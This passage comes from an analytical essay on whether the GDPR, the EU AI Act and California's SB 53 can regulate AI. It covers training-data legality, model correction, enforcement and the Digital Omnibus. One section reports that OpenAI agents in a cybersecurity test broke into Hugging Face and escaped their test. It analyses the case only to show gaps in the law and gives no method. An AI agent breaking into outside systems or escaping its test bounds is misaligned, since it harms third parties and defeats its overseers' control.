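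The Board distinguishes three situations in which a model was trained unlawfully. If the same company trains and runs the model, and the model still contains personal data, the original breach may make its later use unlawful too, depending on the circumstances. If another company deploys the model, authorities should ask whether it properly checked how the developer obtained the data. A company that ignored a published ruling against the developer will find it hard to show that it did. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful.

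In all three situations, authorities can still punish the original breach. They can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that is proportionate. Deleting a leading model would cost its developer far more than the Italian fine.

The opinion leaves nearly every answer to a case-by-case assessment. That is understandable, since the Board was advising authorities rather than assessing a particular company, but a developer can follow the three steps carefully and still not know whether it has passed. The European Commission has since proposed amending the GDPR to address AI training.

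### Correcting a model that has no entry to edit

The best objection to Zanfir-Fortuna's argument is that data protection law does apply to AI but changes too little. Part of the problem is technical. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it is not currently feasible to "untrain" a model so that it no longer uses a particular person's data.

OpenAI instead puts the person's details on a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them from the data for future models. It does this only if it can verify that the information relates to the person who asks, which someone with a common name may be unable to prove. When such a person asks what the training data contain about them, OpenAI will tell them only whether their name appears.

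A blocklist doesn't erase personal data from a model, though it may be enough for someone in Holmen's position. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's output may not stop people with direct access to the model from extracting data. This risk is small while OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, but much greater for models that anyone can download, whose developers can't make users keep a filter.

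The Garante anticipated the problem in April 2023, when it let OpenAI delete data that it could not correct. Three years later, OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it could not remove data from a trained model either. The closest alternative is to train a new model on cleaner data and retire the old one. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, but Article 17 entitles a person who asks for deletion to get it without undue delay, so they should not have to wait for a new model.

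### Few fines, and changes without fines

The other part of the objection concerns enforcement. The Cross-Border Data Forum article is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", a summary of the European record on generative AI. There were already two fines at that point if Luka's is included, and Character.AI has since been fined too. But the fines are small for an industry of this size, and the largest of the three no longer stands.

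GDPR enforcement is not much stronger overall. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB data cited by PPC Land. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 together. Ireland's authority has imposed billions in fines, but noyb, a fierce critic of the authority, says that only 0.6% had been collected by September 2025, with much of the rest under appeal. The money under appeal may still be collected, but a company deciding how much to spend on compliance will notice the delay.

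Zanfir-Fortuna concedes that data protection law is hard to enforce across borders. Authorities in several countries have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but have had mixed success collecting the fines. In Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes*, she calls these cases "a cautionary tale" and says that enforcement abroad is virtually impossible without help from the authorities where the company is based. Her concession is significant because many of the leading AI developers are American.

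The reply is that fines are a poor measure of what authorities achieve, because orders and advice can change products too. The best evidence comes from Italy in April 2023. The Garante listed the changes it wanted, ChatGPT stayed offline there in the meantime, and within weeks OpenAI had added notices, objection forms and an age gate.

In Canada, the cause of OpenAI's changes is harder to establish. OpenAI told the authorities that during the investigation it had built a tool to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in the web pages and licensed data it trains on. It also reported new tests of factual accuracy, formal retention rules, and a way to block single details about a public figure without blocking everything about them. The federal commissioner accepts that OpenAI has significantly limited the personal information it uses to train new models. OpenAI also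 counts ChatGPT's web search as an improvement, because users can check its sources, but it had good commercial reasons to add search anyway. It disputes most of the findings. OpenAI has promised further changes within three to six months, such as a warning to people who use ChatGPT without signing in, and must send the authorities quarterly reports with evidence until it has made them all.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission relies heavily on advising companies before they release products in Europe. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes this as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies come to the commission voluntarily, and its staff point out risks while the design can still change. This process is separate from the commission's formal inquiries. The commission reports a significant increase in such contacts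 over AI, partly because of generative AI.

Advice of this kind can prevent harm that a fine would only punish years later. But outsiders struggle to assess it, because they rarely see the design a company abandoned and the authority is reporting on its own success. Meta's case is an exception because the dispute became public. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on European users' public posts after the Irish authority intervened. It went ahead in May 2025, after the authority had won clearer notices, an easier objection form and filters on the training data. Users who did not want their posts included still had to object.

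## Whether AI also needs its own statutes

Zanfir-Fortuna wants new AI law to build on data protection law. She set out the legal reasons in "Follow the (personal) data", a chapter in the European Data Protection Supervisor's anniversary book, *Two decades of personal data protection. What next?* (2024). In it, she examines five newer EU laws on digital business, including the 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. She argues that data protection law is the "cornerstone" of all five, whether or not legislators explicitly recognised this.

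### The argument from Article 8

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights outranks ordinary EU legislation, and its Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice invalidated a directive on retaining telecoms data. It held that the directive interfered with Article 8 because it provided for the processing of personal data, and that it lacked clear and precise rules limiting that interference. Such interference can be lawful, and in 2022 the Court upheld a directive on airline passengers' data after examining its safeguards.

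From these rulings, Zanfir-Fortuna reasons roughly as follows:

1. Many of the companies that the newer laws cover process personal data, so they already have duties under the GDPR.
2. Four of the five newer laws contain provisions that clearly provide for the processing of personal data. Her example from the AI Act is Article 10(5), under which providers of high-risk AI systems may process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
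3. These provisions interfere with Article 8, so the Court may have to decide whether their rules and safeguards are good enough.
4. All five laws leave the GDPR in force and, on her reading, give it precedence if there is a conflict.

Zanfir-Fortuna does not argue that any of the provisions is unlawful, but she would not be surprised by challenges in the coming years. She is more critical of the enforcement arrangements. Article 8 requires independent authorities to supervise compliance, yet data protection authorities have only a few narrow tasks under the AI Act, such as supervising certain high-risk systems for law enforcement. The EDPS and the EDPB asked legislators to make these authorities the default supervisors, but the legislators declined. Two authorities may therefore apply two laws to the same system and interpret them differently.

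The argument is convincing about which law ranks above which. But the Charter right ranks highest, and the GDPR is ordinary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend. The AI Act can also cover systems that process no personal data, such as a safety component in a lift.

### One practice under two laws

The GDPR and the AI Act often apply to the same conduct when it involves personal data. The AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images of faces from the internet or security cameras. Data protection authorities had already fined Clearview AI for building such a database, partly because it had no legal basis for collecting the images.

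The AI Act's ban still makes a violation easier to prove. An authority mainly has to show that the scraping was untargeted and fed a facial recognition database, whereas under the GDPR it has to assess the company's claimed interest, its notices to the public and its handling of sensitive data. The maximum fine is also higher than the GDPR's, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, though a higher fine is no easier to collect from a company abroad.

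The GDPR is sometimes stricter than the AI Act. The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and treats most other uses as high-risk. The Hungarian data protection authority relied on the GDPR to stop Budapest Bank from using software that guessed how angry its customers were. Under the AI Act, that software would probably count as high-risk, so the bank could use it if it met the Act's requirements.

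Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven who wrote the next chapter of the EDPS book, points out that a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful under other laws. But she worries that judges will be reluctant to use data protection law against a system that the AI Act conditionally permits. If she is right, a dedicated AI statute could weaken data protection law in practice without amending it.

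### Extending the old law or writing a new one

Simon McDougall, a former deputy commissioner at the British regulator, the ICO, argued in 2023 for expanding an existing data protection regulator instead of regulating AI separately. Such a regulator already has investigators, legal powers and experience with AI cases, and companies would not have to answer to a second authority about the same product.

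In 2020, the European Commission suggested that existing law did not specifically cover the transparency, traceability and human oversight of AI systems. The EDPS replied that the GDPR "fully reflects" these requirements for anyone processing personal data. The limit to personal data is a problem for McDougall's proposal, because a regulator with more staff still has no power over AI that processes no personal data unless a legislature grants it. Once the legislature starts writing rules for such systems, the remaining disagreement is largely about which authority should enforce them.

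Smuha favours having both data protection law and AI-specific law. She recalls that opponents of an AI law once used the GDPR as one of their most prominent arguments. It had only just begun to apply, it included rules on automated decisions, and people believed that anything more would stifle innovation. Opinion changed in 2019, after scandals such as Amazon's hiring tool, which ranked women's applications lower, and after the Commission's expert group concluded that non-binding guidance was not enough. People who wanted no further law have therefore used the claim that data protection law already governs AI, although Zanfir-Fortuna does not use it that way.

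The AI Act fills some gaps. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system. Because the right belongs to any "affected person", it applies even if the system did not process that person's data. It also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It could therefore help Palmiotto's asylum seeker, whose claim an official decides using dialect software. But Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, does not let people contest the decision.

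Smuha criticizes the AI Act for treating AI systems like "washing machines or fridges", which only have to meet a list of technical criteria. The Act also generally prevents member states from offering stronger protection, which is one reason she thinks data protection law has become more important since it passed.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, argues for dedicated statutes for reasons that have little to do with privacy. His law, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons. A right to correct their data would not help the victims of a biological attack. Data protection law was never meant for this problem, and Zanfir-Fortuna doesn't claim that it was.

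A more direct challenge comes from the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), he argues that existing privacy law "falls far short" even on the privacy problems that AI causes. He blames the design of the laws, which rely too much on individuals to read notices, give or refuse consent and exercise their rights one company at a time. Someone whose old forum posts are in a training set may not know which companies to write to. But Solove also thinks that better privacy law would help a lot, so he and Zanfir-Fortuna agree that AI regulation should build on privacy law. His criticism applies more strongly to the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, than to the EU, where authorities can act without waiting for a complaint.

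### A break-in by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case is useful for judging whether AI also needs its own statutes because the harm had little to do with privacy.

How the GDPR applies depends mostly on what the agents accessed. If they accessed personal data that the GDPR covers, Hugging Face would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the people concerned. The authority could examine whether Hugging Face's security was adequate, and whether OpenAI was responsible as a controller for any data its agents copied. If the agents took only code or test answers that identified nobody, the GDPR would not apply to the theft.

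The AI Act's duties do not depend on personal data. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could invoke this exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that a test meets that description once the agents are inside another company's computers. But that limit seems meant for planned field trials, not for agents that escape.

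SB 53 comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and it expressly covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Its duty to report incidents is also narrow, covering loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to tell California about a break-in that injured nobody.

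The GDPR has no rule on whether a company may deploy agents with hacking tools, and the two dedicated statutes have rules that may not quite cover this case. This is a good argument for having dedicated statutes and for drafting them better.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the part postponing deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. Until the postponed deadlines arrive, the EU therefore has to rely more on the GDPR to regulate AI, even though its text may change.

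The Commission's main proposal on AI was a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI, subject to the usual balancing test. The EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training, so the article would change less than it might seem. The Commission also wanted to give people an unconditional right to object.

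Accounts of the regulators' response in February 2026 differ. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS saw "no need" for the addition, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they favoured it if legislators added safeguards. Both may be right if the regulators thought the article was unnecessary but could accept it.

In their first compromise text, the member states' governments dropped several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR, including a new definition of personal data and a rewrite of Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, had objected that these changes would affect core structural elements of the law. It welcomed their removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but still warned of "dangerous risks" in what remained in *The Digital Omnibus*.

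In April the governments also came out against Article 88c, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May still left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency from Cyprus, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the idea back as Article 88bis. The European teachers' unions urged governments to reject it in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes the article, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026).

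### What the Council approved

noyb, which brought Holmen's complaint, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. On noyb's reading of the Council text (document ST 14756/2026), processing personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. Companies could use decades-old chats and posts, including those of people who were never their customers. noyb regards the added safeguards as empty, because they refer to duties that would apply anyway.

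Cornelißen reads Article 88bis differently, as keeping the balancing test, because it refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. If so, "automatically" goes too far, since an authority could still find that a particular company's training fails the test. But it would be harder for the authority to argue that training on web data fails in general once legislators had named AI development as a purpose legitimate interest can cover.

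noyb is mostly right about the safeguards. The GDPR's ordinary right to object, in Article 21, already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest, so repeating it there changes nothing. It is also weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's draft, because people must give reasons related to their own situation and the company can refuse on compelling grounds. But Cornelißen reports that the Council would extend the right to AI processing on any legal basis. That would be new for companies that rely on a contract, for example, since Article 21 does not currently cover them.

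Another change could matter as much as Article 88bis. The Council would let developers keep sensitive data, such as health data, in training sets if they did not collect it on purpose. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The second option comes close to accepting the kind of output filter that OpenAI already uses.

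The Council also kept the definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal when held by a third party that cannot identify the people they describe. A developer that buys coded records might then fall outside the GDPR. This change matters more to Zanfir-Fortuna's argument, which applies only to data that the law defines as personal.

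noyb writes that Germany supported the plan. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's known complaints concerned cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have had no quarrel with the AI article itself.

### Legal certainty and slower launches

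The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, supports the Commission's version in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026). It argues that uncertainty over the legal basis for training has held back AI development in Europe, and that unclear law also makes enforcement harder for regulators. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and CnaM, all members of CERRE, gave the project support or input, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the report. Some of these companies would benefit directly from the change.

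CERRE also has reservations, which make the report more persuasive. Article 88c would apply "where appropriate" but does not specify when that is. The Commission did not define the "operation" of an AI system, and member states could bring back a consent requirement through national law. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, is harsher. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that she said the Commission's proposals on AI training "miss the mark" and create more problems than they solve.

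noyb expects the package to benefit mainly the large American companies that already hold enormous amounts of data. CERRE also finds that several measures in the package risk strengthening big incumbents, even though the Commission presented them as help for small firms.

A Governance AI study found that data protection rules had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the US, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). If the figure is right, it supports Zanfir-Fortuna's claim that the law already binds AI companies, since they would be unlikely to hold back products over a law they could ignore. The figure is weaker evidence for changing the law, because it combines delays with blocks, and a two-week delay is a much smaller loss than a permanent block. Some delays, such as Meta's pause in 2024,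 are also the law working as intended.

None of the GDPR changes is law yet. The Council can begin negotiations with Parliament and the Commission only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. If Parliament accepts something like Article 88bis, opponents could challenge it under the Charter, arguing from *Digital Rights Ireland* that a law opening personal data to AI training needs clear and precise limits of its own and that a reminder of existing duties is not enough.
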